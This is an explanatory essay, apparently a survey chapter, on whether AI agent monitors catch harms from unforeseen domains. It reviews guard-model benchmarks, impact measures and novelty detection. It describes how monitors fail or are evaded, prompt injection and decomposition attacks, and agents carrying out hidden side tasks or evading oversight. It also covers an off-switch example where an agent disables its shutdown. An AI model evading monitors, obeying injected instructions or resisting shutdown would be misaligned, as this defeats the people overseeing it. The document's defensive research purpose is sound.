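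The guard also gives low confidence to general rules with little evidence behind them. If reports have confirmed a rule s times and contradicted it c times, the guard models the rule's accuracy with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution and uses a low percentile of that distribution as its confidence in the rule. At the 5th percentile, a rule with no contradictions scores 0.22 after one confirmation and 0.87 after twenty. In the researchers' tests, the narrow rules brought the largest improvements. This suggests that finding where a precedent stops applying is at least as useful as extending it.

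When no stored case is relevant, Kim and colleagues' guard falls back on its original judgement. The memory in *Membrane* (2026) adds an entry when nothing it retrieved covers the case, and can delete an entry that misled the guard. This requires knowing whether the guard's decision was correct. In the hospital, that information might not be available until the first cases of pneumonia.

The hospital's monitor probably wouldn't detect that it had no relevant case. The 45°C command resembles many harmless ones, and if the monitor's memory contained those, they would make the command look safer.

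### Does analogy add anything to background knowledge?

Precedents do seem to help with familiar kinds of case. In the R-Judge experiment, the model's general knowledge stayed the same, but it scored 13 percentage points higher with the closest cases than with random ones. Part of this gain may come from learning the labellers' standards. Luo and colleagues found that the memory helped models adapt to strict or lenient labels, which is useful but has little to do with recognising a new danger.

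The stored cases in that experiment also came from the same collection as the test cases, so many of the matches were probably what Gentner calls literal similarity, in which both the objects and the relations are alike. The ASSEBench test used cases less like the stored ones, but it had no comparison with random cases, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the analogies themselves.

The evidence doesn't show that analogy adds anything to background knowledge in an unanticipated domain. A model that already connects 45°C water with *Legionella* doesn't need the comparison with the food store, and without that knowledge it could infer from the comparison only that something might be growing in the tank.

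A better experiment would use harms from a domain that is absent from the memory, and give the same model one of four things:

- no past case
- a case from another field with the same causal structure
- a case with similar wording but a different structure
- a plain statement of the relevant facts

If the second condition beat the first and third, analogy would be helping. The fourth would show whether a short fact sheet could help as much. The test would also need harmless look-alikes, such as the sealed heating circuit, to count false alarms.

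Analogy is probably most useful for deciding what to look up. A monitor could search for known accidents that began with a similar change, then check whether the same causes are present. If it stopped commands only after that check, a false analogy would usually cause just an unnecessary search and a short delay.

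## Do monitors trained on known harms detect unfamiliar ones?

A monitor that looks up past cases can only use the ones somebody stored. A fine-tuned monitor relies instead on what it learned from its training examples, which may or may not apply to other harms. Developers can check this by leaving a domain of harm out of the training data and then testing the monitor on harms from that domain.

### Holding out a whole domain

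Developers usually test a classifier on a random portion of their data. If the data cover cyberattacks and fraud, so do both the training and test portions, and a good score shows only that the classifier recognises new examples of the kinds of harm it was trained on. A held-out-domain test uses a kind of harm that is absent from the training data. For example, developers might train the classifier on cyberattacks and fraud, then test it on poisoning.

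The result needs two comparisons. The same model before training shows what it could already do, and the same model trained on poisoning shows roughly how much there was to gain. The share of that gain that transfers is:

Share recovered = (score after training elsewhere − score before training) / (score after training in the domain − score before training)

Suppose the AUC is 0.70 before training, 0.90 after training on poisoning and 0.85 after training on the other harms. The share recovered is 0.15/0.20, or 75%. A high share doesn't guarantee a good monitor. If the three scores were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.575, the share would also be 75%, but the monitor would be barely better than chance.

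Testing on a held-out domain is the right test for unanticipated domains, but it is optimistic because someone had to think of the domain, collect examples and label them. The domains that people think of also tend to resemble each other. A developer who left hot water off the list of modules would probably leave it off the list of test domains too. In many of these tests, the testers also describe the held-out harm in the prompt, which they can do only because they anticipated it.

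A monitor can also fail on an unfamiliar case because of the case's format. The table shows the four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar harm with familiar or unfamiliar format, for a monitor trained on chats about cyberattacks.

| | Familiar harm | New harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar format | A chat about breaking into a server | A chat about poisoning a well |
| New format | An agent's commands that break into a server | An agent's command that sets a hospital's hot-water tank to 45°C |

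If the monitor misses the 45°C command, testers can't tell whether the format or the harm caused the miss unless they have also tried the other two unfamiliar cases. The cause matters because developers can fix a format problem by rewriting their existing examples, but this won't help with a harm that none of the examples contain.

An early result on new harms came from Llama Guard, a 2023 guard model. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) reports that Llama Guard's developers fine-tuned it on several harm criteria and found that it could also apply criteria absent from training. But like other guards that read a written policy when used, it received each criterion in its prompt, so someone had already described the new harm.

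### From cyberattacks to misbehaving agents

Martin and Roger ran a more detailed test with Qwen3 models of 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. They used five sets of data.

| Data | What the model classifies | Size | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber harm | Synthetic chats in which the user may want help with hacking, fraud or stalking | 50,000 | Training |
| Chemical harm | Synthetic chats in which the user may want help with chemical weapons | 50,000 | Training |
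| Film reviews | Positive and negative reviews | 25,000 | Training |
| ControlArena | Records of coding agents, some of which take a dangerous action that nobody requested | 4,000 | Two settings for training, two others for testing |
| Covert Reasoning | A model's reasoning about a biology question, sometimes with a hidden maths problem | 1,500 | Testing |

The model reads the question and the text, then answers 1 or 0. Its score is the probability it assigns to 1. Fine-tuning used only this single-token answer, with no written reasoning.

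On the two held-out ControlArena settings, training on cyber harm produced 75% of the gain from training on ControlArena itself. The other data, which are less similar to the test, helped less. Adding cyber examples to ControlArena examples also helped, and performance was still improving when cyber examples outnumbered ControlArena examples 14 to 1. This is encouraging for an operator who has only a few examples of a newly discovered kind of harm.

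In the cyber training data, a user with bad intentions sends one message and gets one reply, whereas in the ControlArena test data, the agent itself misbehaves, usually over several steps. Because both the format and the type of harm changed, the 75% result is more impressive than if only one had changed, but also harder to explain.

Both datasets are about computers, though, and the test prompt described the new harm in some detail, listing unrequested side tasks, sabotage and attempts to evade oversight, then warning signs such as actions missing from the agent's final report. The 75% is good evidence that training carries over to a neighbouring domain once an operator has described the harm, but it is little evidence about distant ones.

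The training also helped in formats the model hadn't been trained on. When Martin and Roger let the 8B model reason in writing before giving a score, training raised its AUC from 0.84 to 0.94, although they had trained it only on single-token answers about cyber harm. Rewording the question, or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0, didn't affect performance.

The researchers asked models to summarise records in which an agent had carried out a hidden side task. Training on ControlArena made the summaries mention the side task more often. Training on cyber harm didn't, but it made the summaries that did mention the task more likely to describe it as suspicious. The cyber training seems to have made the model better at judging what it noticed, without helping it notice more. That would help the hospital only if the monitor had already connected the new temperature with a danger.

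Martin and Roger also found a way to train without labels. The model reasons about each unlabelled example and labels it, then trains to give those labels as single-token answers, and the cycle repeats. After five rounds, its performance was close to that of a model trained on the true labels. This could help operators respond faster to a new harm once they have described it and have some records that contain it.

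These results come from one family of models and a small set of tasks. In a preliminary check with a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning first gave smaller and less consistent gains.

### Overflowing and sticking

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at following its instructions. If every training example comes with the same question, the model can do well by learning which texts are labeled 1, without using the question. Martin and Roger observed two failures of this kind.

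"Overflowing" means that a model applies a broader rule than its prompt specifies. For example, a model trained on cyber harm and asked "Is this a cyber attack?" also flagged chats about chemical harm and misinformation. This is an error in a special-purpose module because a reviewer would receive an alert with the wrong label.

However, overflowing can improve coverage. The earlier calculation of overall recall assumed that modules catch nothing outside their own domains, which is sometimes too pessimistic. Overflowing is also the closest these experiments come to testing a new harm in a familiar format. But nobody decided which extra harms the model would flag, and the ones tested are common subjects of content moderation, so a model could recognise them as misuse without much understanding of either field.

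"Sticking" is when a model keeps answering the question it was trained on after the question changes but the texts stay similar. The researchers trained a model to detect harm in chats, then gave it similar chats and asked "Is the user French?" It kept answering yes for the kinds of harm it had seen in training, although it would have answered correctly before training. Sticking didn't affect the ControlArena results, because those records look different enough from the cyber chats.

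Sticking could be a serious problem for an operator who learns about a new danger and tries to add it by editing a prompt. Suppose the hospital trained its cyberattack module on logs of building commands. After an outbreak, someone changes the question in the prompt to "Could this setting allow bacteria to grow?" The module might keep scoring commands for signs of intrusion, and its low scores would seem to show that the water is safe.

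General instruction training largely fixes both failures. The model practises a wide variety of requests, so it has to read each one. Mixing the two kinds of data at random doesn't work well, because a classification example contributes one token to training while an instruction example contributes about 4,000. In one experiment, the mix contained 3,000 classification tokens and about 800 million others. Martin and Roger got better results by finishing the classification training before starting the instruction training. The model then followed new questions much better and lost only a little accuracy on the task it had trained for.

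This also removes most of the accidental coverage that overflowing provided. An operator who wants a module to flag neighbouring harms should therefore say so in the prompt.

### Why did film reviews help?

A model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones did surprisingly well on Covert Reasoning, an unrelated task in which it had to spot a hidden maths problem. Martin and Roger attribute part of the gain to calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. The untrained model was extremely badly calibrated on Covert Reasoning, and training on almost any yes-or-no question could make its scores more balanced.

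Calibration can't be the whole explanation. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising or lowering all of them by the same amount would leave it unchanged. The film reviews must also have helped the model separate the two groups, for reasons that are still unclear.

This result shows why a held-out test should include a comparison with irrelevant training data. Without the film reviews, we could easily mistake the benefits of practice for knowledge about harm. On ControlArena, cyber data helped more than film reviews did, so at least some of the gain there came from the subject matter.

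### Guard models meet agent trajectories

Martin and Roger started with general models. Many operators instead use ready-made guard models, most of which were trained on chats. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares such guards with general models on complete agent trajectories. It also introduces a guard of the same name, the predecessor of the one in *AgentDoG 1.5*.

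To train the monitor, the researchers generated more than 100,000 synthetic trajectories from a taxonomy of 8 sources of risk, 14 ways an agent can fail and 10 kinds of real-world harm. They kept about half after quality checks, then fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on labelled trajectories.

The table gives each monitor's F1 score on three collections of trajectories. Two of them, R-Judge and ASSE-Safety (the safety part of ASSEBench), came from researchers outside the AgentDoG team. The third, ATBench, has 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories, made with the same taxonomy and method as AgentDoG's training data but with different tools. F1 combines precision and recall: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

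| Monitor | Type | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety | ATBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 94.7 | 78.6 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 91.8 | 78.2 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | General, small | 67.6 | 48.1 | 57.9 |
| AgentDoG, based on Qwen3-4B | New guard | 92.7 | 81.2 | 93.0 |
| ShieldAgent | Existing guard | 84.6 | 82.9 | 70.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Existing guard | 63.2 | 41.2 | 28.2 |
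| Qwen3Guard | Existing guard | 9.0 | 25.1 | 19.5 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | Existing guard | 2.0 | 12.6 | 5.4 |

The large general models beat most of the existing guards, often by a wide margin. ShieldGemma's recall was below 10% on all three collections, and on ATBench it flagged 7 of the 250 unsafe trajectories. The comparison is a little unfair to ShieldGemma, because the trajectories were too long for it and the researchers had to use a different method. ShieldAgent was an exception among the existing guards, scoring higher than every general model on ASSE-Safety.

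Training on trajectories raised the small Qwen model's F1 from 57.9 to 93.0 on ATBench and by 25 to 33 points on the collections from other researchers. The trained model, AgentDoG, beat Gemini 3 Pro on ASSE-Safety and ATBench but not on R-Judge. However, F1 does not show how often a monitor flags safe trajectories. On ATBench, the published figures imply that AgentDoG flagged about 10% of them and Gemini 3 Pro about 6%, so an operator with few reviewers might still prefer Gemini.

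ATBench favours AgentDoG because it uses the taxonomy that AgentDoG was trained on. But it also favours Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were among the four models that helped to label the trajectories.

The researchers suggest that the existing guards did poorly because they follow a new task description less well than general models do, and because many had never seen trajectories in training. The harms were often new to the guards too. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The agent finds three contacts with that name, guesses that the user means a colleague, and pays him. A guard trained to detect hate speech and weapon recipes has no category for this, whether it reads the case as a trajectory or as a chat. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the unfamiliar format from that of the unfamiliar harms.

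AgentDoG's own results on ATBench show that it can handle unfamiliar tools, but every kind of harm in that test was in its training data.

### The same harm in another format

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the format problem directly. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in other formats, which gave 8,482 examples. The same case might appear as a single request, a reply, a longer conversation, a record of one agent's actions and a record of several agents working together.

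They used these to fine-tune Qwen3Guard's smallest version, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The training had three goals:

- Label each example correctly.
- Give different versions of the same case similar internal representations, as long as they have the same label.
- Express high confidence only when the model also does well on the other versions of the case.

The resulting guard, UniGuard, scored an F1 of 66.4 on ATBench, up from 9.8 before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reached only 46.7, so training the model to match different versions of a case added nearly 20 points. On two other collections, which supply a written policy with each case, F1 rose from 4.3 to 64.8 and from 56.7 to 74.9. UniGuard's performance on ordinary requests and replies hardly changed.

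F1 alone doesn't show how much of UniGuard's improvement on ATBench came from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to flag. If the version of ATBench used here was evenly split, like the one in the AgentDoG tests, a monitor that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 66.7. UniGuard's score is about the same. That doesn't mean it flagged everything, but a false-positive rate is needed to tell how much each factor contributed.

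GPT-5.2 scored 66.5 in this test and AgentDoG scored 71.1, both more than 20 points below their scores in the AgentDoG paper. A different version of ATBench or a different prompt could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

UniGuard's training may have taught it the kinds of failure in the ATBench test as well as the format. When the language model wrote the agent records, it had to include one of 14 kinds of failure, such as acting without approval or trusting a tool's results too much. These match the 14 failures in AgentDoG's taxonomy almost one for one, and ATBench was built from that taxonomy.

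Pham and colleagues distinguish cases with an unfamiliar layout from cases with unfamiliar content, such as a new safety domain or a new kind of violation, and do not claim robustness to new domains. Their results support rewriting known cases in many formats, which takes little effort and seems to help.

UniGuard's confidence scores may still be useful for unfamiliar cases, because an operator can send uncertain ones to a person. The researchers set a confidence threshold on their own development data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself. On ATBench it decided 73%, compared with 34% for a version trained without the confidence goal, though that version decided mostly easy cases and had a higher F1 on them. UniGuard's threshold carried over fairly well to a new format, but its confidence scores may not carry over to a new harm, because a monitor that doesn't detect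 anything suspicious in a command may still report high confidence.

### The same model with a different question

A monitor can fail on unfamiliar cases even when it has the necessary knowledge. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) showed this with about 6,200 synthetic agent records and two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides the harmful instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email.

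The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four that used the same general model, Gemma 4, without extra training. These four differ in what the model read and what it had to rate.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC, decomposition | AUC, injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent behind the tasks | 0.96 | 0.52 |
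| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Quotes that another call to the model selected | How suspicious the agent is | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The monitor that rated intent was excellent at detecting decomposition attacks but close to chance on injections. Asking it to rate the agent's action instead fixed this with almost no downside. Using a larger model didn't fix it. Intent monitors built on Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters all scored between 0.58 and 0.71 on injections.

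The monitor scored 0.52 because it couldn't distinguish agents that obeyed the attacks from agents that refused, not because it missed the attacks. Every record in the injection test contains a hidden instruction, and in the harmless records the agent refuses to follow it. A monitor that detects malicious content will therefore detect it in both groups. This one gave its highest score to 63% of the harmless records.

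The test also included two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, which have no category for an agent that obeys an injected instruction. Both did worse on injections than on decomposition attacks. The guards accept only alternating user and assistant messages, so the researchers had to merge the tool results into the user's messages. To check whether merging caused the poor results, they repeated part of the test with each message kept separate. The guards' AUC on injections fell by less than 0.02. Merging therefore doesn't explain the failure, and the missing category is a more likely cause. Both versions still used long agent transcripts, though, so other differences in format could matter.

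AUC also doesn't show whether a monitor flags a record for the right reason. Pramod and colleagues therefore checked whether the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completes the attacker's goal. With at most 10% of harmless records flagged, the monitor that rated actions over the whole conversation caught 94% of decomposition attacks, but its first flag fell in that interval in at most 43%. Most of the other first flags came too early. The researchers examined 21 early flags from their monitors, and many were responses to preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early warning can be useful, but a monitor that flags preparation may be reacting to a suspicious tone, which an unfamiliar harm might not have.

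One Gemma model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tool results. It was also the monitor in the main tests, although several other models gave similar results. The benchmark tests a new route to familiar harms, such as phishing and unauthorised payments, rather than a new domain. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can list all harmful intentions in advance, so scores on any benchmark probably overestimate real safety.

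### How far is the hospital from the training data?

None of these four studies tests a monitor on a harm from a distant field while keeping the format the same. Developers could do that with building-control logs, training a monitor on commands that open locked doors or disable alarms, then testing it on commands that endanger people through water, ventilation or refrigeration. They would ask the monitor only whether each command could hurt somebody. They would also include harmless changes to the same equipment, to check whether the monitor was just flagging unusual settings. By holding out each field in turn, they could measure how quickly recall falls as the test commands become less like the training data.

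The 75% from cyber harm is the most encouraging figure for the hospital, but the ControlArena test depends on differences between what the user requested, what the agent did and what the agent reported, which its prompt tells the monitor to look for. The hospital case lacks these differences because the agent kept to its task and could report its action truthfully, so a monitor could get a perfect score on ControlArena and still approve the 45°C command.

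## Can harm be detected without understanding the domain?

A monitor with no information about hot water could still detect that an action is unusual, that it changes a great deal, or that nobody authorised it. These signals don't seem to require a list of harms or knowledge of the domain, so they might work in domains nobody planned for.

### Novelty

A novelty detector learns what ordinary actions look like and flags those that look different. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The detector trains only on examples from one source, D_in. In use, its inputs come from a mixture of that source and another one, D_out:

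D_test = (1 − π) × D_in + π × D_out

The unknown share of unfamiliar inputs is π, and the detector must classify each input as familiar or unfamiliar. For example, it might flag any action whose vector lies too far from the nearest training example. This approach is convenient for monitoring because developers need only records of ordinary behaviour, which agents produce in large quantities.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input. "Learn" here means that with enough training examples, the expected error gets as close as one likes to the lowest error possible. One obstacle is overlap, because if familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce the same input, no rule can label it correctly every time. Some of the impossibility results hold even without overlap. The researchers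 concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, although detection is learnable in some practical settings, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, were more optimistic. They used a weaker definition of learnability, which requires a learner to succeed eventually but doesn't require anyone to know in advance how many examples it will need. Even this is impossible if we assume only that the two sources don't overlap, because any finite set of ordinary examples fits infinitely many ways of dividing up the remaining inputs.

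Detection becomes possible if a minimum distance separates ordinary inputs from unfamiliar ones. The detector can then accept only inputs close enough to a training example that they can't be unfamiliar. Suppose the minimum distance is 3°C and the ordinary settings in the records are 58, 60 and 62°C. The detector accepts anything from 55 to 65°C and flags the rest, including 45°C.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks often have helpful properties like this separation. Harmful agent actions may lack these properties. For example, a detector that doesn't distinguish between devices will accept 45°C for the hot-water tank if the building's records also include heating circuits that run at 45°C.

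### Why unusual doesn't mean harmful

Even a perfect OOD detector would only identify unfamiliar actions, and most unfamiliar actions are harmless. Computer security has decades of experience with this problem. In *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010), two network-security researchers examined why anomaly detection was popular in research but rare in working systems. They gave several reasons:

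- Machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training examples than at finding something new.
- Ordinary network traffic varies enormously, so it is hard to say what normal looks like.
- An alarm that traffic is abnormal doesn't tell the operator whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap.
- Mistakes are expensive, because an analyst has to investigate each false alarm and a missed attack can do serious damage.
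- Researchers had little good public data for testing their systems.

General-purpose agents probably make most of these problems worse, since doing new things is part of their job.

The rarity of harm adds to the difficulty, as with AgentMonitor. If agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, a detector that flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones will flag 90 harmful actions and about 20,000 harmless ones.

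| Actions | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |
| Total | 20,088 | 979,912 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 20,088 alarms (0.45%) are correct. At five minutes per alarm, one reviewer would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to check them all.

Better recall barely helps. If the detector caught all 100 harmful actions, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 0.50%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.01% would raise it to about 47%. Bayes' theorem shows why:

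P(harmful | flagged) = P(flagged | harmful) × P(harmful) / [P(flagged | harmful) × P(harmful) + P(flagged | harmless) × P(harmless)]

Since P(harmless) is nearly 1 and P(harmful) is tiny, the false-positive rate dominates the denominator.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for a small computer network that produces a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught all 20 of those records and gave a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it gave a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm.

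The 90% recall in the example is also optimistic, because it requires harmful actions to be nearly always unusual. If they look as ordinary as harmless ones, the detector flags 2% of each. Only 0.01% of alarms are then correct, which is no better than picking actions at random.

In the hospital example, a detector that compares the command with all the temperature changes agents make in buildings would not flag a drop to 45°C, because such a change is ordinary. A detector with a separate profile for each device would flag it, because this tank has stood at 60°C for years. However, an agent that is trying to save energy will give many devices settings they have never had before. If it changes 200 of them in its first month, the reviewer gets 200 alarms, of which one concerns the tank. The reviewer can manage that many, but each alarm shows only that a setting is new, so the reviewer still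 has to know about *Legionella* to recognize the danger.

### Recognising the limits of a design

In *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, Wray, Jones and Laird (2025) describe three ways an unfamiliar situation can fall outside the scope of an agent's design. Their examples all involve driving.

| Situation | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Out of distribution | Experience of this combination of familiar features | A car trained on roads with speed limits below 100 mph has to drive much faster |
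| Out of designed-feature scope | A feature that represents what matters, although the sensors pick it up | A camera-based lane-following system meets snow for the first time |
| Out of observation | Any sensor reading that shows what matters | A car near a volcano can't tell lava from rock |

A monitor that uses novelty detection should work best when the combination of inputs is unusual, but it can't respond to something that leaves no trace in its input. For example, a monitor that reads only commands and temperatures can't detect bacteria.

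Wray and colleagues also argue that knowing a situation is new isn't enough to choose a response. A new situation may require immediate action or leave plenty of time to investigate. If a drone's fixed fallback is to return to base whenever it encounters something unfamiliar, it will abandon missions it could have continued safely.

Wray and colleagues propose borrowing from psychological theories of appraisal, which explain emotions as the result of quick, general judgements about a situation. An agent would rate each situation for qualities such as novelty, urgency, how well it suits the agent's goals and how much control the agent has. It would then use these ratings to choose between a fast rule of thumb and slower deliberation. The researchers haven't implemented the idea, so nobody knows yet how well it works. In the hospital, the ratings could easily be reassuring, since the change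 isn't urgent, it serves the agent's goal and the agent can reverse it at any time.

A related proposal is for an agent to act conservatively, or stop and ask for help, when it is confused or torn. It is confused if two beliefs that have served it well lead to contradictory predictions. It is torn if one part of a plan seems very good and another very bad. Suppose an agent rates three parts of a plan at +0.9, +0.2 and −0.8. An agent that goes by the average, +0.1, would carry out the plan, but one that goes by the lowest rating would stop, because a single very bad part is enough to rule the plan out.

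This is a sensible precaution when the agent already has some reason for doubt. It needs a well-chosen threshold, since an agent that stops at every small doubt can't do anything useful. But an agent that doesn't connect cooler water with disease has no negative rating to act on. It rates every part of the plan to save energy by changing a setting as good, without any confusion or conflict.

### Measuring impact

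Instead of asking whether an action is unusual, a monitor can ask how much it changes. Research on this idea began with agents that pursue a badly specified goal and damage other things along the way. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes a common approach, which subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

new reward = reward − β × d(new state, baseline state)

The function d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much weight that distance gets. Choosing d is difficult because a simple count of physical changes would give a broken vase and a moved chair similar scores.

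*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed measuring changes in what the agent could still achieve. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent auxiliary goals in addition to its main one. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

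PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the main goal, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Designers don't have to list possible side effects. Breaking an expensive machine interferes with many goals, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a variety of goals will probably protect the ones people care about too. In tests on small grid worlds, the auxiliary goals could be random, and five were enough to discourage side effects.

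In a made-up case with three auxiliary goals, an agent can save energy by removing a hospital's water heater or by setting the tank to 45°C.

| What the agent could still achieve | Do nothing | Remove the heater | Set the tank to 45°C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hot water at the taps | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Clean laundry | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Warm wards | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| PENALTY | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| PENALTY / SCALE | 0 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

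Suppose the energy savings are worth 1.2 for removing the heater and 1.0 for lowering the temperature. Without a penalty, the agent would remove the heater. With λ = 1, removing it scores 1.2 − 0.67 = 0.53 and lowering the temperature scores 1.0 − 0.04 = 0.96, so the agent would lower the temperature instead. A monitor could use the same ratio and flag any action whose ratio is above, say, 0.1. It would stop the removal and approve the 45°C command.

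### Does an impact measure need a model of the domain?

Adding "patients free of Legionnaires' disease" as a fourth goal, with a value of 10 if the agent does nothing, would hardly change the penalty. Qᵢ is the value the agent would achieve if it pursued goal i as well as possible after its action. To pursue the new goal, the agent would raise the temperature again at the next step, before the bacteria could multiply, so the value might fall only to 9.9. The penalty would then be 1.1 on a scale of 34, a ratio of 0.03.

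Turner and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with an off-switch. An agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and one auxiliary goal gives it a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for escaping shutdown is therefore 1, but it would be 250 if the method compared disabling the switch with actually being shut down. The model-free version of AUP failed this test.

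The proposed solution is to simulate each action followed by a period of doing nothing, then compare the results. If the hospital's monitor simulated six months at 45°C, the value of the fourth goal might fall from 10 to 4. With the other values unchanged, the ratio would be 7/34 = 0.21, and the monitor would flag the command. But this works only if the simulation includes bacteria. In the experiments, the agents that planned ahead looked nine steps into the future using perfect models of their grid worlds, but no such model exists for a hospital.

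The alternative is to learn the values by trial and error. The agents in the grid worlds did this over 6,000 episodes, which would be unacceptable with real patients. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses learned estimates in place of the best achievable values, so the method can handle larger simulated worlds, but it still has to learn those estimates from an environment where the agent can explore. Random auxiliary goals don't solve the problem either, because none of them can depend on bacteria if the monitor's description of the building doesn't include bacteria.

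Impact measures also depend on their baseline. Comparing the world with its starting state penalises changes that would happen anyway, such as a clock's hands moving. Comparing it with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this but can create strange incentives. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal might then throw it away to return the world to the baseline.

Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. This has two disadvantages for monitoring:

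- A slow change can escape, such as lowering the tank by 1°C a week.
- Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, so the measure can't detect an omission, such as an agent that has stopped flushing the taps.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced AUP's values with scores from any set of overseers, which could be small language models or simple rules. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a safe default. The method also adjusts the weight on the penalty during use:

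new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the last action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the violation rate the operator will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, one violation raises λ as much as 19 safe actions lower it. If enough caution eventually prevents harm, the long-run violation rate settles at or below α. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the actual rates were close to the targets.

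This removes the need to calculate Q values, and a language model acting as an overseer could supply the missing knowledge about water, but the monitor would then understand the domain. The adjustment also needs prompt feedback when something has gone wrong. For months after the 45°C command, the system would record no violations and become less cautious.

### Counterfactual harm

AUP treats improvements as changes too, since it uses absolute differences. Counterfactual harm counts only losses. It asks how much worse off someone is than they would have been if the agent had taken a default action instead. If the agent took action a and the outcome was y, the harm is:

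h(a, y) = Σ P(y* under the default | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

The sum covers every outcome y* that the default might have produced, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a gain in one case from cancelling a loss in another.

Suppose that, of the same 1,000 patients, 2 would catch pneumonia with the tank at 60°C and 5 would catch it at 45°C. Each patient has a value of 1 if they stay healthy and 0 if they fall ill. If the 2 patients are among the 5, the lower temperature harms 3 people, and the average harm is 0.003. If neither is among the 5, the lower temperature harms 5 people and protects 2, and the average harm is 0.005. In both cases, the lower temperature causes a net 3 extra illnesses.

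Even a perfect experiment couldn't distinguish these cases, because no patient experiences both temperatures at once. Microbiology suggests the first is more likely, since cooler water wouldn't protect anybody from *Legionella*. The measure therefore needs a causal model of the domain as well as statistics. It also needs a sensible default. If the tank had already been at 45°C when the agent arrived, leaving it there would count as harmless if the default were "do nothing", but harmful if it were "follow the safety guidance".

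If the monitor's model does not link water temperature to illness, it predicts the same number of illnesses at both temperatures and calculates a harm of zero. The formula defines harm clearly, but the monitor still has to predict the consequences.

### Authorisation

A monitor can check whether the agent has permission to take an action instead of predicting the action's consequences. An allow-list specifies the actions the agent may take and blocks all others. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. A scope check determines whether an action belongs to the task the user delegated. Ordinary software can enforce an allow-list, but a scope check involves interpreting the user's instructions.

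For unanticipated domains, an allow-list has a major advantage over a harm taxonomy because it blocks whatever its designers didn't think of. If the designers listed only office software, the agent can't operate a boiler. Least privilege also limits the damage when every monitor fails.

These controls also block useful actions. People use general-purpose agents partly because nobody has to list every task in advance. If an agent issues 2,000 commands a day and 3% are not on the list, somebody has to review 60 requests a day and may start to approve them without much thought. Broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python code, avoid these interruptions but remove much of the protection because they cover so many different actions.

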